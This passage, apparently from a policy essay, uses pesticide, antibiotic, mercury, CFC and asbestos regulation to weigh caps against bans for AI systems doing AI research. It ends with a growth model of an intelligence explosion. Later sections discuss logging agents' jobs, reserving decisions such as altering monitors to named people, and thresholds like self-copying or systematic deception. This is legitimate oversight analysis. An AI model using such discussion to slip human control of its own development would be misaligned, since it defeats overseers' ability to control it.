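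The German Environment Agency found this in EU sales data from 2011 to 2021. It sorted the sales into the four groups by each substance's status in 2021. Sales fell only for substances that had lost their approval. Because the sales of those substances are multiplied by 64, their decline accounted for most of the recorded fall in risk.

Withdrawing a dangerous pesticide does reduce risk, and an indicator should show that, but this one overstates the reduction. Bär, Knillmann and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards sustainable plant protection*, a paper for the German agency, that unapproved substances are usually about as hazardous as candidates for substitution and should also have a weight of 16. With that weight, the official fall in the example above would be 9% instead of 41%.

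Many substances also leave the market without failing a safety review. *ЕС променя правилата за одобрение на пестицидите*, a report by the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT, describes an analysis of 241 substances due for a fresh review since 2011. Regulators refused to renew 54 because they had proved more dangerous than expected. For another 111, the manufacturers never applied or gave up before a decision, sometimes because of the cost. Bär and colleagues expect that farmers buy little of the products companies drop for commercial reasons, so these withdrawals may not distort the total much.

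The indicator also counts kilograms without adjusting for potency. To kill aphids, a farmer can spray a hectare with 250 grams of acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid insecticide that is hazardous to bees, or with about 37,500 grams of maltodextrin, a carbohydrate. The indicator multiplies the weight of both by 8. A farmer who switches from maltodextrin to acetamiprid therefore reduces the spraying's official risk by more than 99%. Bär and colleagues would correct this by dividing the sales of each substance by its normal dose per hectare before applying the multipliers.

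Tests on French sales data show how much these choices matter. In *Evaluation of two indicators according to the objectives of the Sustainable Use*, Garnault, Barbu and colleagues (2024) compared HRI1 with an older French indicator that counts standard doses, so that powerful insecticides used in small amounts are not overlooked. They calculated how each indicator would have changed in several hypothetical cases. The figures are percentages of the 2011–2013 average.

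| Case, based on sales in 2021 | HRI1 | Standard doses |
|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 67.1% | 94.5% |
| Farmers stop using all insecticides and do not replace them | 63.1% | 78.5% |
| Ban on the fungicide mancozeb, fully replaced by other products | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Ban on the weedkiller glyphosate, fully replaced by another | 43.8% | Unchanged |

HRI1 would hardly change if France gave up every insecticide, yet France would meet a 50% target by replacing one weedkiller with another. The dose count has the opposite weakness, because it does not fall when farmers switch to safer products. In February 2024, during farmers' protests, the French government replaced the dose count with HRI1 as the measure for its national plan.

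A cut in total tonnage can also leave most of the harm in place. PAN Europe's *EU Commission spreads unscientific information about pesticide reduction* cites a Dutch government research institute's estimate that three insecticides cause about 90% of the pesticide pollution in the country's water. All three are pyrethroids, which farmers use in tiny doses, so total tonnage could fall without any cut in their use.

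The EU's experience is therefore weak evidence for percentage caps. PAN Europe's *EU citizens more at risk from pesticides show new EU statistics* attributes one year's 6% fall in the indicator to bans on a few highly toxic products, including mancozeb, and says that farmers otherwise continued as before. PAN Europe campaigns against pesticides, but the German agency's independent analysis supports the same conclusion. The bans caused most of the indicator's decline, which was counted as progress toward the overall target.

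### A second target, and a law that failed

An overall pesticide target could not guarantee a cut in the more hazardous products, because farmers could meet it by cutting something else. The EU partly foresaw this and set a second target, to halve the use of "more hazardous" pesticides. *Use and Risk of Chemical Plant Protection Products*, by Italy's environment agency, ISPRA, defines these as products that contain a candidate for substitution. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) gives its first objective as reducing the use and risk of chemical pesticides, "in particular those containing more hazardous active substances".

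The two measures diverged in 2021, when the overall indicator fell by 6% while use of the more hazardous products rose by 5%, according to AgroPages, a trade news site. By 2023, when the Commission said it had met the overall target seven years early, use of the more hazardous products had fallen by only 27%. Without a separate target for these products, the EU would have had no official sign that their use still had to fall further.

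The 2022 proposal would have turned both aims into law. According to the European Parliament's *Pesticides*, its environment committee voted in October 2023 to go further, with cuts of 65% for the more hazardous products and 50% overall, both measured from the 2013–2017 average. The full Parliament rejected the regulation a month later, and the Commission withdrew it in 2024 during the farmers' protests, leaving the targets in place but not legally binding.

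In December 2025 the Commission proposed to stop the regular reviews of most approved substances, which now take place every 10 to 15 years. If legislators agree, the EU will impose many fewer of the bans that have produced its recorded progress. By April 2026 the Commission was also considering how to improve its indicators or develop new ones, and the European Ombudsman had received a formal complaint about HRI1, according to Diari de Girona's *Alarma a Europa pels pesticides* (2026).

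### The case for targeting hazard

Pesticide Action Network UK (PAN UK), a British charity that works with PAN Europe, has long argued that governments should target the most hazardous products. PAN UK's *Introducing a UK Pesticide Reduction Target* (2018) calls weight "a meaningless and misleading metric" because newer chemicals do the same job in much smaller amounts. It says modern neonicotinoids are 10,000 times as potent as the older insecticide DDT. A country could replace DDT with neonicotinoids, report an enormous fall in tonnage and leave its insects worse off.

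PAN UK also wants regulators to act on hazard alone, as UNEP advises for chemicals that cause cancer. PAN UK (2021) argues that if officials instead allow a dangerous product on condition that workers wear protective clothing or do not spray near houses, they must enforce every condition, and any failure may cause irreversible harm.

But PAN UK's *Human Health Recommendations for the UK Revised National Action Plan* asks for two targets, one for toxicity and one for total use. The first would make the most harmful products the priority, and the second would reduce effects that scientists do not yet understand, such as those of several pesticides acting together. This is probably the best argument for an overall cap where knowledge is poor, because a hazard target works only on hazards already identified.

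In March 2025 the British government adopted a pesticide target that tries to measure toxicity properly. Its *NAP target explainer* (2025) describes 20 measures of the pressure that pesticides put on the environment. Four cover how a substance behaves after spraying, such as how long it stays in the soil, and 16 cover how poisonous it is to wildlife, including bees, birds, fish and earthworms. The government combines these properties with surveys of farmers' pesticide use. Each measure must fall by at least 10% between 2018 and 2030.

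Denmark, which developed the original Pesticide Load Indicator, combines its measures into one score and taxes pesticides according to their hazard. *Five methodological updates of the Danish Pesticide Load Indicator* (Vandevoorde, Kudsk and colleagues, 2025) explains that Britain tried a single score but gave it up because a few substances with extreme values dominated the total. Britain instead sets a minimum cut for each of 20 measures, so an improvement for fish cannot offset a deterioration for bees.

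By 2022, three years before the government announced the target, 16 of the 20 measures had already fallen by 10% or more. The measure for poison that bees swallow had fallen by 98%, while the one for parasitic wasps had risen by 45%, though that estimate is very uncertain. The government credits the withdrawal of several high-risk pesticides and a general fall in use. For bees, the most important withdrawal was probably the EU's ban on outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, which took effect in December 2018 and also applied in Britain. As in the EU, bans seem to have caused much of the decline, but this indicator at least shows where the gains occurred.

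PAN UK's *UK Pesticide National Action Plan finally published* criticises the target for covering only arable farms and leaving out human health. The target also imposes no new restrictions on farmers, so it is a goal for the government rather than a cap on anyone.

Even a careful indicator depends on test data. The Danish version gives a substance a hazard of zero wherever data are missing, so an untested pesticide looks safe. Vandevoorde and colleagues propose assuming a high hazard instead when setting taxes, which would give manufacturers a reason to supply the missing data. A regulator in any new field would face the same choice about untested uses.

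### Antibiotics on farms

Farm animals receive antibiotics to treat and prevent disease and, in some countries, to make them grow faster. Each use gives resistant bacteria an advantage, and those bacteria can pass to people. Some of the drugs matter much more than others because doctors reserve them for infections that few other drugs can treat.

The Dutch government began with an overall target, telling livestock farmers to cut their antibiotic use from 2009 levels by 20% by 2011 and 50% by 2013. It later set a target of 70%. Sales fell by 58% by 2013. Officials recorded each farm's use and compared it with that of similar farms, so they could press the heaviest users to change. Alejandro Dorado-García and colleagues (2016) found in *Quantitative Assessment of Antimicrobial Resistance in Livestock* that resistance in the animals' gut bacteria fell as use fell, although the link was stronger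 for some drugs and species than others.

But the Dutch also restricted particular drugs. In 2010, chicken hatcheries stopped using ceftiofur, a relative of important hospital antibiotics called cephalosporins. The country's monitoring programme reported that about 18% of *E. coli* from chickens resisted this type of drug in 2010, and about 8% in 2011. The government later required a laboratory test before vets could use the most critical drugs. The Dutch results therefore cannot show what a percentage cut would have done alone.

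Denmark used weights in its "yellow card" scheme, which since 2010 has sent warnings to pig farms whose antibiotic use exceeds a set limit. In 2016 the government began counting each dose of certain critical drugs ten times toward a farm's total, and in 2017 it added colistin, a last-resort drug for people. Colistin use on pig farms soon fell almost to zero. Farmers could treat most of the same infections with other drugs, so a weight of ten was enough to make them give up colistin first.

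Danish pig farmers voluntarily stopped using cephalosporins in 2010. Yvonne Agersø and Frank Aarestrup (2013), in *Voluntary Ban on Cephalosporin Use in Danish Pig Production*, found that the share of pigs at slaughter carrying bacteria resistant to these drugs fell from about 11% to under 4% within a year.

China provides the most dramatic figures. It was using large amounts of colistin to make animals grow faster when Chinese scientists reported in 2015 that a gene for colistin resistance could jump between bacteria. From the end of April 2017, the government banned colistin as a feed additive for growth but still let vets use it to treat sick animals. Yang Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in Colistin Resistance and mcr-1 Abundance in Escherichia coli*, measured what followed:

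| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Production of colistin feed additive | 27,170 tonnes (2015) | 2,497 tonnes (2018) |
| Colistin-resistant *E. coli* in pigs | 34.0% (2015–16) | 5.1% (2017–18) |
| Colistin-resistant *E. coli* in chickens | 18.1% (2015–16) | 5.0% (2017–18) |
| People carrying *E. coli* with the gene | 14.3% (2016) | 6.3% (2019) |

As with Sri Lanka's pesticide bans, researchers had no region without the ban for comparison, and farmers may have changed other practices at the same time. But resistance fell quickly in both animals and people, as expected if the ban caused it. A percentage cut in all antibiotics might have achieved much less, since farmers would have chosen between colistin and other drugs on price.

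When the effects of different drugs interact, a cut in total use can also reduce harm that a ban on one drug leaves in place. In 1995, Denmark banned avoparcin, a growth promoter related to the hospital drug vancomycin. *Effect of Abolishment of the Use of Antimicrobial Agents for Growth Promotion* (Aarestrup et al., 2001) reports that vancomycin resistance in one kind of gut bacteria fell from 73% to 6% in chickens by 2000. In pigs, it stayed at about 20% until farmers also cut back on another drug, tylosin, and then fell to 6%. The bacteria in pigs seem to have carried the genes for resisting both drugs together, so tylosin use helped vancomycin resistance survive.

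### Mercury in small-scale gold mining

One treaty uses both tools on small-scale gold mining with mercury, which millions of people do. The mercury sticks to the gold in crushed ore and forms a paste called amalgam. Miners then heat the amalgam to drive off the mercury, and breathe some of it in. This kind of mining is the largest human source of mercury emissions to the air.

The Minamata Convention on Mercury, which governments agreed in 2013, requires each country with significant mining of this kind to write a national action plan. The plan must include a target for reducing mercury, which the country sets for itself. It must also include steps to eliminate four practices:

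- adding mercury to all of the ore, instead of first separating out the small part that contains most of the gold;
- burning amalgam in the open, without equipment to catch the vapour;
- burning amalgam in residential areas;
- using cyanide on material that still contains mercury, which makes the mercury more likely to spread into water and wildlife.

Treating all of the ore can take many grams of mercury for each gram of gold, while treating only the richer part takes little more than one, so ending whole-ore treatment achieves much of the cut that a reduction target aims for. But burning a given amount of amalgam releases the same mercury in a kitchen as in a distant field. A target in tonnes would treat the two alike, whereas the ban on burning in residential areas protects families in their homes.

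The list was possible because researchers already knew which steps exposed people most, and because miners had affordable alternatives, such as simple devices that capture the vapour for reuse. The target covers the mercury that remains. It is hard to say whether the combination works, because most of this mining is informal, much of the mercury is smuggled, and governments mostly estimate how much miners use. The treaty also sets no date for ending the four practices.

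### What evidence would settle the question

A regulator in a new field would first need to know how unevenly the harm is spread across uses. If the worst tenth of uses does about a tenth of the harm, a cap on the total is enough. If the worst tenth does nine tenths of the harm, as the three insecticides seem to do in Dutch water, the regulator needs either a ban on those uses or a cap that weights each use very accurately by the harm it does.

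The regulator would also need to know what the worst uses are worth to the people who profit from them. It could find out by imposing a modest cap and seeing which uses they drop, rather than by asking them. If total use falls by 10% and the dangerous use falls by 30%, the cap is reducing the dangerous use. If the dangerous use does not fall at all, a tighter cap will probably reduce it only after the less profitable uses have gone.

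Finally, someone must measure the harm separately from the indicator. Researchers could check American lead limits against blood tests, Sri Lanka's pesticide bans against hospital deaths, and China's colistin ban against resistant bacteria in people. HRI1 had no such check, so the EU could report success for years while critics argued about its multipliers.

For AI, the first of these questions is open, and the answer to the second looks discouraging for a plain cap. A company told to cut its capabilities research would drop its least productive experiments first. If AI systems that do research become the company's most productive researchers, it will keep them running and cut other work. Larsen and Dean's proposed logs would at least show this, because they would identify every job an AI agent started. An auditor could compare the agents' share of research compute before and after the first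 cut. If their share rose enough to cancel the fall in the total, the cap would have failed to reduce the practice that worries people most, and the regulator would have to weight that work more heavily or ban it.

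## Can a dangerous practice be defined, and what takes its place when it is banned?

If a cap does not cover AI agents that do AI research, a government could ban that work specifically. It would have to define exactly what it was banning and might have to defend the ban in court, and companies would look for the closest legal substitute. American regulators faced most of these problems with spray cans and asbestos.

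### Spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers once used in fridges, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC use at the time. In March 1978 three US agencies banned CFCs as propellants in all but "essential" sprays, such as some inhaled medicines and products for maintaining aircraft.

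EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) credits the ban with cutting CFC use in aerosols by about 95% and the country's total use by nearly half. But CFC releases from aerosols had already dropped before the ban, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, because many producers had switched to other gases or to hand pumps, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). *Reduction of CFC usage in US exempted and excluded aerosols* later put CFC use in the sprays that the ban left alone at 25.5 million pounds a year, or 5% of the 1973 figure. The ban therefore finished a change that was already well under way, and it was easy to obey. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced the proposed timetable, it noted that most sprays outside the affected groups already used other chemicals.

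CFC use grew in refrigeration, foams and solvents, which the ban did not cover, and by 1985 Americans were using more CFCs than they had before 1974. If the ban left 53 of every 100 tonnes in use, the remaining uses had to grow by only 9% or 10% a year to offset it within seven years. Global production also began rising again as companies found new applications, according to a report from the Clinton White House.

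When CFCs were banned from aerosol cans, the propellants that replaced them did far less harm to the ozone layer. But the ban did not limit total CFC use, so growth in other uses, such as refrigeration, could cancel out the reduction. That growth was not quite substitution, since refrigerators and aerosol sprays serve different purposes.

The ban's wording covered only propellants, so companies could still put CFCs in sprays as solvents or active ingredients, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). CFC party streamers and noise horns stayed on sale until EPA banned them by name in 1993.

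### From a 50% cut to a phase-out

In 1985 scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. Two years later the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and required a 50% cut by 1998. These percentage caps applied to a risk-weighted total, in which each gas was weighted by how much ozone it destroys.

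Pacific Northwest Laboratory, in a report for the US Department of Energy, pointed out that countries still using CFCs in aerosols could meet the early cuts just by restricting that use, which the United States had already done. The United States therefore had fewer easy cuts left.

Measurements then showed that the ozone layer was thinning over much of the northern hemisphere too. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The faster schedule was easier to accept because industry was already cutting production faster than the law required. By the start of 1993, American production of the most damaging chemicals was more than 40% below the Protocol's limit, and EPA credits much of this to a tax on CFCs and the announced phase-out.

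The phase-out allowed exemptions for essential uses. A use qualified only if it was necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society, and had no feasible alternative. Most of the exempted CFCs went into inhalers for asthma and other lung diseases. Laboratories received a small allowance, and the United States could use methyl chloroform, another ozone-depleting chemical, to make solid rocket motors. Governments had to request an amount for each use, and the exemptions shrank as alternatives appeared. The last CFC inhalers left the American market at the end of 2013.

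The 1978 ban let American companies use CFCs for anything except propelling non-essential aerosols. After the phase-out, they could use newly produced CFCs only for exempted essential uses, so anyone who invented a new use needed permission. This closed the loophole that had undone the aerosol ban. The 50% cap that preceded the phase-out gave industry time to find out which uses were hard to replace.

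### Replacement by a close relative

Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in making hard plastics and bringing out the print on till receipts, can mimic the hormone oestrogen. As shoppers and regulators turned against it, many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, which has a similar structure. Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed the available studies in *Bisphenol S and F* (2015) and found bisphenol S and another substitute, bisphenol F, about as hormonally active as BPA. The EU restricted BPA in receipt paper from January 2020 and added bisphenol S to its list of substances of very high concern in 2023.

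CFCs were also replaced by related chemicals. The first replacements, HCFCs, add much less chlorine to the upper atmosphere but still damage ozone. The next ones, HFCs, do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. Sprays, including inhalers, accounted for about 6.5% of American HFC emissions in 2015, according to figures in EPA's *Transitioning to Low-GWP Alternatives in Aerosols* (2016).

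Regulators can reduce this problem by banning a class of chemicals instead of one. In the 1970s CPSC planned to cover two named CFCs and any other fluorocarbons with similar physical and chemical properties. A class ban may include harmless chemicals, so Congress tried another method in 1990. It told EPA to review each substitute for an ozone-depleting chemical and to forbid it if a less harmful one was available. But courts struck down EPA's attempt to restrict the propellant HFC-134a, as Spray Technology & Marketing's *What does global warming potential mean for the aerosol industry?* reports. The main ruling, in 2017, held that EPA could not use a law about replacing ozone-depleting chemicals to make companies replace HFCs, which do not deplete ozone.

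### What a court required for asbestos

Asbestos fibres cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would prevent 202 deaths over 13 years, or 148 if later deaths counted for less, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down most of the ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act let EPA act against an "unreasonable risk", but only with the least burdensome measure that would protect people adequately. EPA therefore had to show more than that asbestos kills. It had compared a ban with doing nothing, and the court wanted it to:

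- consider milder measures, such as warning labels and exposure limits, and explain why each would not be enough;
- weigh the costs and benefits of banning each kind of product;
- examine the harm that substitutes might do, once companies had produced credible evidence of it.

Asbestos brakes were EPA's strongest case, accounting for about 102 of the 148 deaths the ban would have prevented. The court still rejected the brake ban, because the agency had not properly considered whether cars with other brakes would stop less well and cause more road deaths. EPA's case was weaker for asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings, where a ban would have cost $200 million to $300 million and prevented about seven deaths. The court said that more than a dozen Americans would die from swallowing toothpicks in the same period.

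The decision left EPA with a ban on new uses and on a few products that had already gone out of production. The agency did not ban another existing chemical under the same power until 2019, after Congress had removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016. In March 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. It ended imports for chlorine makers at once but gave their eight remaining asbestos plants five to 12 years to convert. Opponents challenged the rule, and the case went to the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025 EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan a month later, leaving the ban in force and the lawsuit undecided.

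An agency that had to defend an AI ban under the old asbestos standard would probably lose. It would need to show that waiting periods, monitoring and compute caps were all inadequate, and nobody has tried most of them. Calculating the value of the lives saved would not help either, because a judge could not determine from today's evidence whose estimate of the risk was right. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths, which American agencies would value at roughly $80 billion or more. If an opponent's expert put the chance at one in a billion, the same method would give $80 million.

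Congress can avoid much of this by writing the ban into the law itself, as it did with leaded petrol in 1990. Courts require agencies to justify their choices in detail, but they rarely ask Congress to prove that a statute is worth its cost. Officials would still have to justify any decisions the statute leaves to them, such as the yearly adjustment of the compute threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Since 2024, American courts have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Unless Congress clearly let the new department define "superintelligence", judges would decide what it meant.

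### Three ways to define dangerous AI

A law can define what it bans in three ways, each with its own weakness: by outcome (what the finished system can do), by proxy (something measurable that tends to go with danger), or by practice (something a company does).

| Definition | A case it wrongly catches | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | A chatbot that beats most people in written exams but acts only when a doctor asks it a question | A model just below the line that does most of the research for the one that will cross it |
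| Proxy: more than 10²⁵ calculations in training | A new chatbot no more capable than GPT-4, from 2023 | DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model from 2025 that used about 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Practice: using AI to do AI research | A safety researcher who has one model search another's records for signs of deception | A much larger and more dangerous model that people design without AI's help |

The outcome definition targets what people fear, but drafters disagree about its threshold. The Sanders and Casar text covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. A system better than people at 70% of tasks would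 be illegal under the first definition but not the second.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a corporate lawyer's post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more basic objection. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Some campaigners define the AI they want to ban as whatever could lead to human extinction. A court could not establish that a system fits that definition until the harm had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce the law. The lawyer wants rules that apply to earlier steps and hold companies liable regardless of intent. The model is nuclear controls, which use thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. For AI, the lawyer suggests thresholds for abilities such as copying itself without help, gathering resources on a large scale or deceiving people systematically, though only as illustrations.

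The comparison with nuclear weapons is less helpful than it looks. The figures for plutonium and uranium are amounts that inspectors try not to lose track of, and no treaty bans owning that much. Inspectors can also weigh plutonium, whereas identifying "systematic deception" requires a test, and testers would argue about how much deception counts. The lawyer is right that a ban must apply before the harm occurs, but the suggested thresholds are not much more precise than the definitions they would replace.

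Some replies accept that the definition will be vague. An earlier post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, asked whether a vague definition would make a ban unworkable. Ordinary law does rely on vague terms, and courts still manage to separate murder from manslaughter. The lawyer answers that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial, and that killers face prison, while companies facing fines will build right up to the legal limit. The Sanders and Casar bill does threaten prison, but US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids.

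Other readers doubted that precise wording is what holds companies back. Countries refrain from building nuclear weapons partly because fissile material is hard to get and partly because they fear sanctions or air strikes, and a clever reading of a treaty would not remove either obstacle. On this view, a company determined to build superintelligence would get around any definition unless officials were prepared to punish evasion. Campaigners can also call for a ban before the legal definitions are settled. American campaigners called for a ban on assault weapons, and the drafters of the 1994 law then defined a large magazine as one that held more than ten rounds. Campaigners against superintelligence could likewise leave the details until later, although drafters would still need to find a similarly clear limit.

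### The compute threshold

The lawyer expects politicians who lack a good definition to choose a compute threshold, because compute is easy to measure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the think tank LawAI, explains that a company can estimate compute before it starts training, officials can check it afterwards, and only large developers come near the limit.

The article recommends using the threshold to trigger closer scrutiny, not as a measure of danger. The EU uses its 10²⁵ threshold roughly this way. A company above the line has to evaluate and report on its model, so if a harmless model is caught by mistake, the company only has to do some extra paperwork. If models above the line were banned, the company would lose the model entirely.

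Most estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run, but the EU's law also counts work such as fine-tuning and generating training data. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁴ calculations each for pretraining and reinforcement learning. The law's method gives a total of 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold, while the usual method gives 9 × 10²⁴, which is under it. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the threshold might miss reasoning models, which gain much of their ability after pretraining, unless regulators read the law's wording very broadly. In January 2025 a Berkeley team reported turning an existing model into a reasoning model for less than $450.

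A fixed threshold also becomes looser as methods improve. Research cited in the LawAI article estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take about 6 × 10²³ in three years. To keep up, officials would have to lower the threshold by about 60% a year, and each cut would cover more companies with harmless models.

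Scher and colleagues set their limit ten times lower, at 10²⁴, and would require approval for runs above 10²². They chose a low figure because nobody knows what size of run is dangerous. They also concede that a compute limit is not enough on its own, and would ban some research into better algorithms. That ban would again require defining the prohibited practice.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argues in his personal newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that people confuse weak and strong recursion. Weak recursion means using a technology as an important input in making better versions of it. Ironworkers used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and AI has helped people build AI for years. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor.

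Ball wants laws to keep people in control of AI development, "not just in name but in actual fact". He opposes a ban on weak recursion because it would stop useful work in fields like medicine and damage safety. Companies use AI to monitor their agents, defend their networks and study how models work.

The distinction is sound at the extremes but much harder to apply to the cases between them, and people don't agree on what the terms mean. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* divides the subject into "easy" and "hard" kinds. The easy kind is AI researchers replacing human ones and building better AI, which is close to what Ball calls "strong". The hard kind is an AI that redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals. If a judge read a ban on "recursive self-improvement" in the hard sense, the law would permit nearly everything Ball wants to forbid. Chen, Wang and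 Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, describe a range from models revising their own answers, through models training on data they generated, to AI doing AI research.

Ball's own test is to ask who specifies the task. METR studied AI research inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Ball suspects that human researchers did most of the specifying, and so calls this weak recursion. That seems a fair reading of what is public. But the test would fail as a law. Consider four arrangements:

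- a researcher designs an experiment and a model writes the code;
- a researcher asks for a cheaper way to train, and agents design and run 200 experiments over a weekend;
- a manager asks for a better model, agents choose and run every project, and the manager signs off the final training run;
- agents decide to build a successor and build it.

In the first three cases, a person specifies the task. The third is almost the same as the fourth in practice, because a person contributes only one sentence and one signature. A company would therefore never need to go beyond the third. Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that self-improvement has no single starting moment. He thinks it is still useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun, but a prosecutor would need a more exact definition.

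The METR study also shows how hard proof would be. METR had extensive access and still reported substantial uncertainty about how much of the speed-up came from AI. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. Asbestos regulators could at least count cancers among workers, but an AI regulator would be trying to prove that people had lost practical control of research inside a company, using records the company wanted to keep secret.

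A more workable law would list decisions that only a named person could make, without mentioning recursion. These might include starting a training run above a set size, changing how a grader rewards a model, altering the monitors or letting a new model work on its successor. A log can record who made each decision. Companies could still comply in name only. An engineer who approves 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and if she never refuses one, she is probably not controlling anything. The law could set a minimum review time or require auditors to look at refusal rates. These measures are also proxies, and companies would learn to satisfy them, but an auditor could use evidence to dispute a company's claims of compliance.

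Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), proposed a simpler rule, under which the laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else could. Howard said that the frontier then could not advance, by definition. That is doubtful, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one, and the old leader could do the same once it fell to second place. Howard does not want to slow AI down and offered the rule as a challenge to companies that say they do.

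### What makes a practice easy to ban

A ban is easier when outsiders can see the practice, when people can readily do something else instead, and when few people have a good reason to keep doing it.

| Practice | Can outsiders see it? | Is there a ready alternative? | Are there many good uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC propellant in sprays | Yes, by testing a can | Yes, other gases and pumps | Few, mainly medical |
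| Asbestos in brakes, 1989 | Yes | Disputed | Yes, stopping cars |
| Training runs above 10²⁵ calculations | Mostly, because they need many chips | Partly, existing and smaller models | Many |
| Any use of AI in AI research | No | Yes, but slower | Many, including safety work |
| Strong recursion | Only from company records | Yes, research that people direct | Few |

A ban on strong recursion does well on two of the three counts. Companies can do without the practice, as they do now, and even Ball, who opposes broader bans, would support a law against it. But nobody outside the company can see strong recursion happening, so a list of visible decisions is more promising than a definition. A ban on all use of AI in AI research does badly on nearly every count, and would also push companies to relabel the work as ordinary software engineering or move it to contractors the law doesn't cover.

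But banning only strong recursion has the same weakness as the aerosol ban, because it would remove the most alarming use and leave weak recursion free to grow. If people stay formally in charge while AI does a growing share of the work, progress could still reach the speed the ban was meant to prevent, just as CFC use in foams and solvents offset the cut in aerosols. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by also limiting the total. For AI, that would mean combining the ban with a cap on research compute, or allowing AI research by AI only for listed purposes and adding to the list as each proved safe.

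## When AI speeds up AI research, does a cap change the outcome or only the date?

A government cap that halves sulphur dioxide emissions reduces the harm for as long as it lasts, because emitting one tonne does not help a power plant emit the next. AI research may behave differently, because it produces better AI models, which can do some of the next round of research. A company that obeyed a cap would still be improving the tools it uses for further research.

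Epidemics also feed on themselves, and slowing one doesn't necessarily stop it. Suppose each infected person infects three others within a week. If everyone cuts their contacts by 70%, each infected person infects only 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. If people instead take a drug that slows the virus, so that each still infects three others but over two weeks, the outbreak still reaches almost everyone, but later. In the simplest model of AI research, a cap on compute works like the drug, delaying the outcome without changing it.

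### A simple model of AI doing its own research

Economists who study growth often assume that progress depends on how much effort goes into research and on how hard new ideas have become to find. Here is a version for one company whose AI does all the research. Let A be the quality of its AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of each chip. Let K be its total compute and c the share of compute it gives to research. The research effort is then A × cK, because software twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. The growth rate of A is

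θ(cK)^λ × A^(λ−β)

where θ is a constant and the two exponents have these meanings:

- λ is how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, it raises the speed by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Better software therefore speeds progress up by doing more research, but also slows it down because the easy improvements have already been made. If λ is smaller than β, the second effect is stronger and progress slows unless the company adds compute. If λ is larger than β, each improvement comes sooner than the last and growth accelerates without limit, which AI forecasters call an intelligence explosion. With K constant, the model's software level becomes infinite after a time of 1/((λ−β)g), where g is the initial growth rate. No real quantity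 becomes infinite, so something outside the model must limit growth by then.

Suppose software quality starts growing at a rate that would double it every nine months, so g is 0.92 a year. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the explosion comes in about 26 months. The first doubling takes 7.6 months, the second 5.4, the third 3.8 and the fourth 2.7.

Now suppose a cap cuts the share of compute for research from 64% to 19%, as in Larsen and Dean's example. Research compute falls by a factor of about 3.4, and the effect on the date depends on λ:

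| | Explosion with 64% on research | Explosion with 19% on research | Time stretches by |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 0.5 | 2.2 years | 7.3 years | 3.4 times |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 4.3 years | 7.9 years | 1.8 times |

The cap changes c but not whether λ is larger than β. If λ is larger, any share above zero only postpones the explosion. If people do the research instead of AI, A^λ drops out of the formula and only A^(−β) remains. Each improvement then makes the next one harder, so growth can't run away, though it may still be fast at first. This is the strongest theoretical reason to restrict the use of AI in AI research as well as the total amount of research.

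### How long a delay could be

The table assumes that the company's compute stays constant, which flatters a share cap. If compute doubles every year, a company under a 15% cap always has the research compute that an uncapped company would have had about 2.1 years earlier. In this model the cap therefore can't delay the explosion by more than 2.1 years, whatever λ and β are. The actual delay is shorter, particularly if the explosion was already close:

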